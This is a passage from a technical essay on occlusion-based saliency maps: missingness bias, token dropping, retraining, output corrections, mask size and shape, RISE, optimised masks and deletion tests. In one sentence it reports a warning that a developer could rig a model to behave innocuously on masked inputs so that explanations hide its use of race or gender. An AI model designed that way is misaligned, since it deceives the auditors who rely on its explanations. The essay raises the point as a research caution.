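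The evidence suggests that a single square produces some bias in convolutional networks, but much less than the crossword results would imply. It is hard to say how much this bias distorts a particular map.

### Putting a number on the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure that they trace to Jain and colleagues. It compares how often a model predicts each class before and after masking:

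$$B = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of original images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked images. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a model labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", and masking changes the shares to 20% and 80%, $B$ is about 0.19. If the shares don't change, it is 0.

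In one of their examples, a vision transformer trained on brain scans changed its prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. It still drifted towards "healthy" when they avoided masking the central areas most likely to contain a tumour. Without that precaution, the result would be hard to interpret, because $B$ counts a change to "healthy" as bias even when the mask hides the tumour and "healthy" is a reasonable answer. $B$ can also miss errors that cancel out. A model that wrongly changes "tumour" to "healthy" as often as the reverse gets a $B$ of 0.

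Sridhar and colleagues also warn that someone could exploit a model's unusual behaviour on masked inputs to hide its use of attributes such as race or gender. For example, a developer could make the model follow a harmless rule whenever part of the input is covered.

### Dropping the covered tokens

A vision transformer can run without the covered tiles because its attention layers accept any number of tokens, the lists of numbers that each encode a tile's content and position. To hide one of the 196 tiles in a 224-pixel image, the user deletes its token and passes the other 195 to the attention layers. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, so the other tiles don't shift to fill the gap.

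In each attention layer, a token collects information from the others as a weighted average, with weights

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k \in V} e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_j$ is a relevance score that the layer computes and $V$ is the set of tokens present. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first layer. If the user drops the last one, the other two get weights of 0.625 and 0.375. A blacked-out tile would instead keep a weight of its own and add information about a black square to the average.

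In Jain and colleagues' tests, ViT-S kept many of its original labels even with large parts of the image missing, and its predictions didn't concentrate in a few classes. Its LIME explanations were the same for all eight colours, but token dropping uses no colour, so this doesn't show that they were right. Better evidence is that removing the regions they ranked highest changed the transformer's label faster than removing those chosen by random explanations or explanations made for other models. The architecture accounts for some of the improvement, since even blacking out pixels caused much less bias in the transformer than in the ResNet.

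In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use a token-dropping version of the occlusion scan to look for spurious cues across a dataset. They drop each of the 196 tokens in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They claim that the input stays within the model's "natural input space". That claim seems too strong, because an ordinary vision transformer sees only complete images in training. A set of 195 tokens with a gap is therefore also unusual, even though the model can process it.

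The gap may do little harm in practice. Jain and colleagues trained another ViT-S with half the tokens missing, and it responded to missing tokens much as the ordinary one did. The medical results are less reassuring, because Sridhar and colleagues found that a simple correction to the model's outputs often left less bias than masking tokens in a transformer. Token masking must therefore have left some bias in those cases.

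Token dropping can also remove only whole tiles. Jain and colleagues drop every token that the patch touches, so a 45-pixel patch can remove a 64-pixel square, about twice the intended area. And the user has to change how the model runs, which a vendor's closed product doesn't allow.

Convolutional networks can't drop tokens, because their filters slide across a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi's alternative, layer masking, carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow band inside the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values to avoid a sharp edge. It then updates the mask to match the layer's output and sets the hidden positions to zero again. Layer masking kept a ResNet-50 above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half the image removed in 16-pixel squares. Transformers were still more robust, and the method requires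 access to the network's internals.

### Training on masked images

Another remedy is to train the model on partly covered images. Jain and colleagues adapted a 2018 procedure by Hooker and colleagues called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a random half of the squares blacked out in the training images. The network had to learn the right label from what was still visible, and black squares were no longer a useful clue that an image showed a maze or crossword.

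This largely worked. The retrained ResNet kept its labels much longer as squares disappeared, and LIME's explanations of it were now clearly better than random ones. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

The map then describes the retrained model, which may rely on different evidence. Suppose the original model recognises a bird species only by its red beak, which fits inside one square. If half the squares are hidden during retraining, the beak is missing from about half the training images, which encourages the retrained model to learn the wing pattern as well. Covering the beak might then barely change its score, and a user who took the map to describe the original model would wrongly conclude that the beak didn't matter.

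The objection no longer applies if people use the model trained on masked images, because the map then describes the model in use. Only whoever trains the model can do this, and they have to choose the masks in advance. A network that has learned to ignore black squares may still react to a grey circle. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that retraining may not be feasible when the masks vary widely in shape.

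### Correcting the scores

Several methods leave the model's weights alone and adjust its outputs. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, proposed one called Occlusion+. A separate network gives each covered image an inlier score $s$, based on how closely its features match those of any known class. The scale runs from 0 for a completely grey image to 1 for the original. Occlusion+ multiplies the covered image's probability by this score before subtracting:

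$$\phi_p^+ = f(x) - s\, f(x_{p \to \text{fill}}) = \phi_p + (1-s)\, f(x_{p \to \text{fill}})$$

Occlusion+ is meant to discount confident predictions on strange inputs. But its extra term is never negative, so an unusual-looking cover can only raise a patch's value. Suppose the original probability is 0.90, and $s$ is 0.8 for two covered images. If covering the face lowers the probability to 0.20, the face's value rises from 0.70 to 0.74. If covering a patch of carpet lowers it to 0.88, the carpet's value rises from 0.02 to about 0.20. If the cover itself caused part of the original drop, Occlusion+ makes that error larger.

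The reported results are mixed. The deletion test removes pixels in the map's order of importance and averages the model's remaining probability for the class, so a lower score is better. The pointing game measures the share of maps whose highest value falls inside the labelled box around the object, so a higher score is better.

| Dataset and model | Deletion: occlusion | Deletion: Occlusion+ | Pointing game: occlusion | Pointing game: Occlusion+ |
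|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.179 | 0.152 | 0.933 | 0.950 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.183 | 0.251 | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Pascal VOC, VGG-16 | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.881 | 0.841 |

Deletion improved by 15% in the first row and got worse in the other three. Occlusion+ did better in every row on Qiu and colleagues' own version of the deletion test, but that version uses the same inlier score as the method itself. In a study, 39 participants clearly preferred the Occlusion+ maps. They judged ten images, chosen from those where the two maps visibly differed, and could not tell which map better matched what the model used. Training the extra network for ImageNet took 144 hours on four graphics processors, far longer than Jain and colleagues needed to retrain a ResNet-50.

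Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, takes much less computation than retraining. It replaces a masked image's logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. They fit the matrix $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that the corrected predictions on masked images match the model's predictions on the originals, with a separate fit for each fraction of the image that is masked. In tests on brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue, MCal often left less bias than retraining, although retraining did best on the brain scans.

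Suppose a black patch anywhere in a scan adds 2 to the "healthy" logit. The original logits are 2 for "tumour" and 0 for "healthy", which gives a tumour probability of 0.88. Covering an irrelevant area lowers this probability to 0.50. Covering the tumour also reduces the "tumour" logit to 0, so the probability falls to 0.12. The occlusion map therefore shows drops of 0.38 for the irrelevant area and 0.76 for the tumour. Subtracting 2 from the "healthy" logit in the covered scans changes these drops to 0 and 0.38, the values a neutral cover would have given.

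The correction works this well only because the assumed bias is the same everywhere, and in that case the uncorrected map already had the patches in the right order. MCal takes the logits as input but not the patch's position, so it can't fully remove a bias that varies across the image. Its training target is also questionable because it is the original prediction even when the mask hides the tumour, so training could shrink score drops that reflect real evidence.

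In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) correct the model's confidence instead. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Their method, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before softmax. It groups images by how much of each is covered and learns a separate $T$ for each group. If one of two classes leads by 4 logits, a temperature of 2 lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.88. The order of the classes stays the same, so ReCalX never changes the predicted label.

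They report that ReCalX improves calibration on perturbed images and makes explanations more robust. An earlier paper on the method, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), also found that the explanations matched object locations and human perception more closely. Their theoretical guarantee for individual explanations bounds the average squared error by twice the worst calibration error plus $\sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)}$, with probability $1-\delta$. At 95% probability, this bound rules nothing out for occlusion values between −1 and 1, because the square root alone is about 4.9 and the squared difference between two such values is at most 4.

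ReCalX is also less useful for an occlusion scan than for LIME, where the covered share of the image can vary from copy to copy. In a scan, every patch covers about the same small share, so every covered image gets the same temperature. With ten equal ranges of covered share, the original image would get that temperature too, and the correction would only divide every value on a logit map by $T$.

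Most of these measurements concern image classifiers. With a vision-language model, which takes text as well as images, a user could ask the model what it relied on instead of covering parts of the image. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested such self-reports in ten models by comparing them with what happened when the whole image or the whole text was missing. On one dataset, the models attributed their answers to the text alone for 48.8% of items, but their behaviour supported this for only 25.5%. The two figures come from different prompts, which may explain part of the gap, but self-reports still don't look like a safe substitute for a scan. Because the test removed whole inputs, it doesn't show how these models respond to a grey square over part of an image.

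## The size and shape of the mask

Even with a fill that removes content cleanly and causes no missingness bias, the user still has to choose the mask's size and shape. An occlusion value applies to a whole patch, so this choice determines which combinations of pixels the scan tests. For the same image, model and fill, a wider square can produce a map that peaks in a different place.

### What the patch size does

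A large patch gives one number for everything under it. Suppose a patch covers a Pomeranian's ear and a tennis ball. Hiding the ear alone would lower the probability of "Pomeranian" by 0.15, and hiding the ball alone would raise it by 0.12. If the two effects add, hiding both lowers the probability by only 0.03, about as much as hiding a piece of carpet might. Smaller patches that covered the ear and the ball separately would have shown both effects.

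Large patches also make locations vague. Suppose the score depends on a single pixel. Every 45×45-pixel patch that covers this pixel produces the full drop. If the scan uses a stride of 1 and averages the results from overlapping patches, as Captum does, the map shows a mark 89 pixels wide that peaks at the pixel and fades out over 44 pixels in each direction.

A small mask may leave enough of a cue visible for the model to use it. For example, suppose that in a strip of twelve cells, cell 3 shows a dog's name tag and cells 7, 8 and 9 show its body. The tag adds 1 to the score, and the body adds 2 as long as any of its three cells is visible. With a mask one or two cells wide, covering the tag lowers the score by 1 and covering part of the body doesn't change it, so the map peaks at the tag. A three-cell mask can hide the whole body, which lowers the score by 2 and moves the peak to the body.

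Averaging over three-cell windows moves the peak back to the tag's end of the strip. Each body cell averages only 0.67, because two of the three windows over it leave some of the body in view. The averaged map doesn't peak at the body until the window is five cells wide.

The position of a patch's edges can matter as much as its size. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) demonstrated this on a photograph of several goldfish. The method divided the picture into polygons, showed the model random selections of them, and credited the visible polygons with the resulting score. At first, each fish had its own polygon. When Sakowicz drew a new boundary through the highest-ranked fish, a different fish ranked highest. When Sakowicz divided that fish too, the top rank returned to part of the original fish.

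Sakowicz calls this effect feature slicing. The boundaries were deliberately placed to produce it, so the example doesn't show how often it happens by accident. An ordinary scan with a short stride is less prone to it, because the square will usually cover a small cue completely at some position, but a cue larger than the square gets sliced at every position.

### Either cue or both

The product and the maximum, used earlier to show that occlusion values need not add up, also show what a scan misses by covering one region at a time. Suppose a bird classifier uses two cues, a red beak and a striped wing, and an image contains both. In one version of the model, either cue is enough for a score of 1, so the score is the maximum of the two. In the other, the model needs both cues, so the score is their product.

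| Visible cues | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Beak only | 1 | 0 |
| Wing only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An occlusion scan compares the last row with the two above it, so each cue again gets 0 in the first version and 1 in the second.

A patch large enough to hide the beak and the wing together would get a value of 1 in both versions. This reveals the dependence in the first version but can't separate the two cues. If the cues are at opposite ends of the bird, no square of reasonable size will cover both.

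### Averaging over all combinations

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For images, the players are regions and the payoff is the score. Imagine starting with every region covered and revealing the regions one at a time in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when that region appears. Sarpong and Commey give the formula for $d$ regions:

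$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all regions, $S$ is a set of visible regions, and $v(S)$ is the score when only those regions are visible. The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in $S$ come before region $i$ in a random order. With two cues there are only two orders, so each cue comes first half the time.

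| Model | Rise if the cue appears first | Rise if it appears last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Each cue gets one half in both models, and the values add up to the total score of 1. Occlusion measures only how much the score rises when the cue is added to an image that already shows everything else. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single coalition (one choice of $S$).

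They add that this estimate is unbiased when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside. That doesn't seem right, because even if beaks and wings varied independently across all photographs, occlusion would still give 0 or 1 here instead of one half. The gap comes from how the model combines the cues, and it disappears only when the effects of the regions are additive.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four of these properties: the values add up to the total, interchangeable regions get equal values, a region that never changes the score gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their values. These properties are attractive, but the average hides a practical difference between the two models. A mud splash on the beak would be harmless in one model and make the other fail, yet the beak gets a value of one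 half in both. Reporting the first and last rises separately distinguishes the models and takes fewer runs than a full Shapley calculation.

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of regions, or about 34 million scores for 25 regions. In practice people sample random orders instead, and they still have to choose a fill.

Shapley values also depend on region boundaries. In the earlier model, where either cue is enough, a grid line might cut the beak into two regions that are useless on their own. The wing then adds 1 unless it appears after both halves of the beak, which happens in one third of the orders. Its value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and each half of the beak gets 1/6, so the grid line alone reduces the beak's total share from 1/2 to 1/3.

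### Grey squares against blurred circles

Fong and Vedaldi used the pointing game to compare three kinds of cover on about 20,000 photographs from COCO. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, define the covers precisely:

- Squares of 35 by 35 pixels, with hard edges and the mean colour as fill.
- Circles 35 pixels across, with edges softened by a Gaussian blur of 10 pixels. These circles blur the image instead of painting over it, again with a standard deviation of 10 pixels.
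- Blurring circles of random size and position. Among the 10% that lowered the score most, they took the smallest and used its centre as the point.

Each kind used 784 masks per image. The squares were placed on a 28 by 28 grid with a stride of 8 pixels. (The supplement also gives the stride as 28 pixels, presumably a confusion with the number of positions in a row.) The "difficult" images contain at least two classes of object, and the target class covers less than a quarter of the picture.

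| Cover | Hits, all images (%) | Hits, difficult images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-edged grey squares | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Soft-edged blurred circles | 45.41 | 37.45 |
| Circles of random size | 42.31 | 33.87 |

Fong and Vedaldi expected the blurred circles to do better than the squares, because soft edges and blur are less likely to create artefacts. The circles did do better, but only by about one percentage point.

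The result is also weak evidence about the effect of shape, because the edge, fill and size changed along with it. A circle 35 pixels across has 79% of the area of the square. Softening the edge that heavily also lowers the mask's strength at the centre to about 0.78, so no pixel gets the full blur unless the mask was rescaled afterwards.

Fong and Vedaldi also expected the random circles to do well if a small cover that greatly lowers the score is a good sign of importance. The circles beat most of the gradient-based methods in the comparison but lost to both fixed-size covers. Their sizes were drawn from the areas of labelled objects in 8,000 other COCO images, and the typical circle was about 48 pixels across. Even with sizes based on real objects, the random circles did worse than a fixed size of 35 pixels, although the rule for picking the final point also differed.

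### Methods that don't fix the shape

Several methods avoid choosing a square or a circle in advance. Superpixel methods cover regions that follow the content of the image. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, averages over thousands of random soft masks, and Sakowicz's Voronoi-RISE does the same with polygons. Optimised-mask methods, including extremal perturbations, search for the mask that changes the score most. Each method replaces the choice of shape with other choices, and the user must still choose the fill.

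| Method | What determines the shape | What someone must set instead |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | a segmentation algorithm | the algorithm and the number of regions |
| RISE | random draws on a square grid | the grid size, the share of cells left visible |
| Voronoi-RISE | random draws on polygonal meshes | the number of cells and meshes, the visible share, the strength of the blur |
| Optimised mask | a search that weighs the score against penalties | the penalties, the mask's resolution, the jitter |
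| Extremal perturbation | a search at a fixed area | the area |

### Superpixels

A square over the edge of a dog hides part of the dog and some of the grass around it. A superpixel follows colour boundaries, so it is more likely to hide only one of them, and the resulting map looks much more like a picture of objects. However, the map now depends on the segmentation. If a brown dog lies on a brown carpet, the segmentation algorithm may put the dog's back and part of the carpet in one region, and the map will give them the same value.

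A good segmentation has its own drawback, because a cover that follows an object's outline can still show what it hides.

When regions differ in area, ranking them by total effect can reverse the order given by effect per pixel. A scan with equal squares avoids this problem. Suppose covering a region of 2,000 pixels lowers the score by 0.40, and covering one of 200 pixels lowers it by 0.10. The first region has the larger total effect, but the second has two and a half times the effect per pixel. XRAI, a related method that Sarpong and Commey describe, divides each region's total by its area, though leaving the total undivided is just as defensible.

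Once the segmentation is fixed, the map can't be finer than its regions. Fong and Vedaldi make this criticism of LIME.

### Random soft masks

RISE covers many parts of the image at once. With the original settings, each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each visible with probability 0.5. The program enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth interpolation, which gives the cells soft edges. It then cuts out a 224 by 224 pixel square at a random offset, so that the grid lines fall in a different place each time. It multiplies the image by this mask and runs the model on the result. Sakowicz lists 8,000 masks per image for a ResNet-50 and 4,000 for VGG-16, an older convolutional network.

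The value of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{Np} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f\big(x \odot z^{(n)}\big)\, z^{(n)}_i$$

where $N$ is the number of masks, $p$ is the probability that a cell is visible, and $z^{(n)}_i$ is the visibility of pixel $i$ in mask $n$, from 0 to 1. This is roughly the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

This helps with the two-cue models. Suppose the beak and the wing are in different cells and $p = 0.5$. If either cue is enough, the model's score is 1 whenever the beak is visible, so the beak gets 1. A background pixel gets 0.75, because at least one cue is visible in three quarters of the masks. If the model needs both cues, the beak gets 0.5 and the background 0.25. The beak therefore gets 0.25 more than the background in both models, whereas occlusion gave it 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

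A RISE map therefore has no natural zero. A pixel the model ignores completely gets the average score over all the masks, and only differences within the map mean anything. How far the cues stand out depends on $p$:

| Probability that a cell is visible | Contrast if either cue is enough | Contrast if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

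When most of the picture is visible, RISE behaves much like occlusion, and a cue that another cue can replace almost disappears from the map. Cues that are sufficient on their own dominate the map when most of the picture is covered. The user decides which combinations of regions count most by setting $p$. Sakowicz recommends keeping between 20% and 50% of the cells visible, based on experiments rather than this argument.

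The grid size takes the place of patch size. According to Sakowicz, a grid coarser than about 6 by 6 gives stable but imprecise maps, and one finer than 12 by 12 gives noisy maps unless the user runs more than 10,000 masks. Part of the noise comes from background cells that happen to be visible with the object in many masks, which raises their scores too. A mask with small cells is also less likely to show a whole cue.

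A mask with soft edges can hide less of a picture than it seems to. Sakowicz dimmed 50 random ImageNet photographs and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough for the model to rank the labelled class first for 90% of them. Many half-covered pixels at the edge of a cell may therefore still inform the model, and in that case a mask that covers half its cells hides less than half the picture.

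RISE's random masks did better than a sliding square in results that Sakowicz quotes from the original RISE paper. For VGG-16, RISE scored 0.098 and the sliding square scored 0.116 on the deletion test, where lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the map's order of importance, so a higher average score is better. On this test, RISE scored 0.666 and the sliding square scored 0.592.

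However, RISE changes more than the mask's shape, because it also covers about half the image at once, in scattered blocks. This risks the crossword-puzzle errors that Jain and colleagues measured. RISE's cells are larger than the squares in their main test and have soft edges, which probably reduces the problem without removing it.

### Squares against polygons

Sakowicz's comparison of RISE with Voronoi-RISE isolates the effect of cell shape much better. A Voronoi mesh divides the image into polygons, each covering the area closest to one of a set of randomly scattered points. Sakowicz expected these irregular polygons to fit objects more closely than squares, especially when the cells are large. Voronoi-RISE used 1,000 different meshes per image in place of RISE's random offsets, with a blur chosen to match RISE's soft edges. Both methods used the same number of cells, visible share and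 number of masks.

The results for a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images were:

| Test | Squares | Polygons |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.0988 | 0.0917 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.6582 | 0.6659 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.8732 | 0.8602 |

Polygons did slightly better than squares on deletion and insertion and slightly worse at pointing, and the pattern was the same for VGG-16. These differences are smaller than those Sakowicz found between the original RISE results and the reproduction. For reasons that remained unknown, square cells scored 0.6582 on insertion in the reproduction and 0.7267 in the original paper, a gap about nine times the one between squares and polygons.

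A smaller experiment on 200 images varied the number of cells. With half the cells visible, the pointing-game scores were:

| Cells | Squares | Polygons |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.713 | 0.759 |
| 25 | 0.789 | 0.807 |
| 49 | 0.854 | 0.807 |
| 81 | 0.859 | 0.835 |

Polygons raised the pointing score when the cells were large and lowered it when they were small, which partly supports what Sakowicz expected. Cell size had a much larger effect than cell shape. Going from 16 to 81 square cells raised the score by almost 15 points, while replacing squares with polygons changed it by less than 5 in either direction.

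The strength of the blur also seemed to matter more than the shape. RISE ties its blur to the grid size, and Sakowicz made it adjustable only because polygons required a different way of softening the edges. In a search over 2,352 combinations of settings, the strength of the blur influenced the scores far more than the polygons did. The search used only two photographs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to be careful with any comparison of mask shapes that doesn't match the blur.

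### Searching for the mask

Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask comes from a search for the smallest cover that makes the model lose the object. Each pixel $u$ has a cover strength $m(u)$ between 0, for untouched, and 1, for fully blurred. (They write it the other way round, with 1 for untouched.) The search minimises

$$\lambda_1 \sum_u m(u) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f\big(\Phi(x_\tau; m)\big)\big]$$

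The first term penalises covering a large area. The second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels of the mask, where $\nabla m(u)$ is the difference in cover strength from one pixel to the next. The third is the score of the covered image, where $\Phi$ applies the cover and $x_\tau$ is the image shifted by a small random amount $\tau$. This jitter, at most 3 pixels in their implementation, favours masks that still work when slightly out of place.

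The search adjusts a mask of 28 by 28 cells rather than individual pixels, and the program enlarges the mask eightfold and smooths it. The search begins with the smallest centred circle that removes 99% of the score, then takes 300 steps, each using the model's gradient to adjust all the cells. Because it needs the gradient, the search, like FIDO, can't run on a closed product.

Their standard settings are $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$, $\lambda_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta = 3$. If the area penalty counts the 784 cells of the small mask, covering 100 of them adds 0.01 to the penalty, so the search will cover them if that lowers the probability by more than 0.01. The exponent $\beta$ penalizes sharp edges much more than gradual ones. A jump from 0 to 1 between two cells adds 0.01, while two half-steps add only 0.0025, because $2 \times 0.5^3 = 0.25$.

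Searching for a joint mask solves one of the two-cue problems. If either cue is enough for the model, the search has to cover both the beak and the wing, so both appear on the map, whereas occlusion gave them zero. But if the model needs both cues, covering one is sufficient, and the area penalty discourages covering the other, so the map leaves out a cue the model needs. The choice of which cue to cover may depend on their sizes or on the starting circle.

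Fong and Vedaldi also describe the reverse search, for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high. This search would keep one cue for the first model and both for the second. Running it alongside the deletion search would distinguish the models, much as the first and last rises do for Shapley values. Fong and Vedaldi preferred the deletion search because its maps looked better. They explain that when a difficult image starts with a low score, it may be hard to raise the score in the reverse search without introducing artefacts.

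Anyone can check a mask of this kind by editing the image. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon but not the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. A possible reason is that spoons seemed more common than jars in some of the training photographs. In a photograph of a truck, another attribution method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850.

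The results on larger collections are mixed. When Fong and Vedaldi used the maps to draw boxes around objects in about 50,000 ImageNet images, the optimised mask had an error rate of 43.1% with its best box-drawing method, against 48.6% for grey squares. In the pointing game, it hit the object in only 37.49% of images, fewer than any of the three sliding or random covers. They hadn't expected it to do especially well on either test, because a minimal mask may cover only a small part of an object, or something outside it.

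These figures come from a version that used a tenfold area penalty and an exponent of 2, and lowered the scores of the top five classes together. With the standard settings and a single class, the best error rate for the boxes was 46.0%. Retuning the method accounts for about half of its advantage over the squares.

### Artefacts in the sky

An optimiser that is free to draw any mask can find patterns that disrupt the model's prediction without hiding the object. Fong and Vedaldi used a constant colour as the fill for a photograph of a pole against the sky. The search left the pole uncovered and drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, and the model stopped recognising the picture correctly. When they combined constant colour, noise and blur in another example, the mask formed elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup.

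The search requires only a small, smooth mask that produces a low score, and both masks qualify. Someone who read the first one as a map of importance would conclude that the model recognises poles by the sky. Missingness bias is much worse here than in an ordinary scan, because an optimiser will exploit any unusual response it can find, while a grey square triggers one only by accident.

The jitter, the low-resolution mask and the smoothness penalty are all meant to prevent this, as is the blur, which creates fewer sharp contrasts. The pole example used the standard penalty strengths, which weren't enough with a constant fill.

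As a check, Fong and Vedaldi simplified the masks from their standard method into hard-edged shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images. The scores fell quickly whether the fill was blur, noise or a constant colour, although they had used only blur to find the masks. A mask that depended on some fine detail of the blur would probably have failed this test.

These protections also limit which masks the search can produce. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method gave poor maps for very small objects and attributed this to the two penalties. So although the method has no patch size, how well it works still depends on the size of the object.

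### Fixing the area

The area penalty is hard to set because its effect depends on the image. Suppose that hiding a dog's head takes 60 cells of the mask and lowers the score by 0.5, and that hiding the body takes another 100 cells and lowers it by a further 0.3. At 0.004 per cell, the penalty for the head is 0.24, which is less than the drop in score, but the penalty for the body is 0.40, which is more, so the mask covers only the head. At 0.002 per cell, the penalty for the body is only 0.20, and the mask grows from 60 cells to 160. If the model is less confident about a second photograph and every drop is half as large, the penalty of 0.002 gives a mask of 60 cells again. A user who compared the two masks made with that penalty might think that the model had used less of the second dog.

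Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, includes a successor from 2019 by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi called extremal perturbations. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the user sets the area $a$ directly, and the search looks for the mask of that area with the greatest effect on the score. In the version that lowers the score, this is

$$m_a = \underset{m\,:\;\text{area}(m) = a}{\arg\min}\; f\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

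Fixing the area removes the trade-off between area and score, so there is no $\lambda_1$ to tune. With $a$ set to 60 cells, the mask covers the head in both photographs of the dog. Masks of equal area are also easier to compare across images, because any difference in the remaining score comes from what they cover, not how much.

A fixed area can still be wrong for a particular image. If the model uses only an eye that takes up 20 cells, a 160-cell mask will also cover 140 cells that don't matter, and a 10-cell mask will cover only part of the eye. Trying several areas helps, because the score should stop falling once the mask covers everything the model uses, but each area needs a new search.

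## Whether tests can choose the right mask

Changing the mask's fill, size or shape can change the map of the same image, so researchers want a test that shows which map is most faithful, meaning closest to what the model uses. The most common tests cover parts of the image and track the model's score, so they also require a choice of fill. A few experiments avoid this by planting a known cue in the model. Occlusion did well in one of them, though the cue was unusually easy to find.

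### The deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test, which Qiu and colleagues ran on Occlusion+, has four steps:

1. Rank the patches (or single pixels) from the highest value on the map to the lowest.
2. Cover the top patch and record the model's score.
3. Keep it covered, cover the next patch too, and record the score again.
4. Continue until no part of the image is visible, then average the recorded scores.

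If the map ranks the important patches first, the score falls early and the average is low. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the test as follows, except that they add the scores up instead of averaging them:

$$\text{Deletion}(x,u) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x,\,u_{1:i})\big)$$

Here $u$ is the order of the patches, $u_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ of them, $d$ is the number of patches, and $\Pi$ covers the listed patches with a fill. The insertion test starts from a completely covered image and uncovers the patches in the same order, so a higher average is better:

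$$\text{Insertion}(x,u) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x,\,\neg u_{1:i})\big)$$

where $\neg u_{1:i}$ means every patch except the first $i$.

Suppose a photograph of a Pomeranian has four patches: face, ear, ball and carpet. One map ranks them in that order, and covering them one after another gives probabilities for "Pomeranian" of 0.20, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05, an average of 0.11. A second map ranks them in reverse, which gives 0.88, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.05, an average of 0.63. The first map does much better on the deletion test because its average is lower.

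### The test needs a fill too

The operation $\Pi$ in both formulas is the same one that makes an occlusion map, so the tests have the same problem of choosing a fill. If the deletion test uses the same patches and fill as the scan, its first step only repeats a measurement from the scan. Removing the patch with the highest occlusion value leaves the lowest score, so no other map can do better at this step.

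Missingness bias also carries over from the map to the test. If a grey square on the carpet lowers the score because the square looks like another object, the occlusion map ranks the carpet highly. A deletion test with grey squares then covers the carpet early and the score falls, which counts in the map's favour even though its ranking is wrong.

A linear model makes the circularity exact. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and the fill is a constant brightness $r$, the deletion score is

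$$\text{Deletion}(x,u) = f(x) - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}(x_{u_i}-r)$$

The multiplier $d-i+1$ is largest for the first patch and shrinks with each later one, because a patch covered early stays covered for more steps. Ranking the patches by $w_i(x_i - r)$, their occlusion value with fill $r$, therefore gives the lowest average. This means the test favors whichever occlusion map was made with the same fill as the test, whether black or grey. If the black and grey maps rank the patches differently, the test can't show which is right.

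Picard and colleagues prove this for a fill of zero. Occlusion then ties for first with RISE, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, because all four rank the inputs of a linear model in the same order. These methods are also best on the insertion test.

They also claim that the plain gradient is best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each covered pixel, but the proof seems to contain a sign error. Suppose $f = 2a + b$ with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$, so the score is 1.1. The noise averages 0.5, so it raises the average score by 1 when added to $a$ and by 0.5 when added to $b$. Covering $a$ first, which is the gradient's order, gives average scores of 2.1 and then 2.6, which is worse than the 1.6 and then 2.6 from covering $b$ first.

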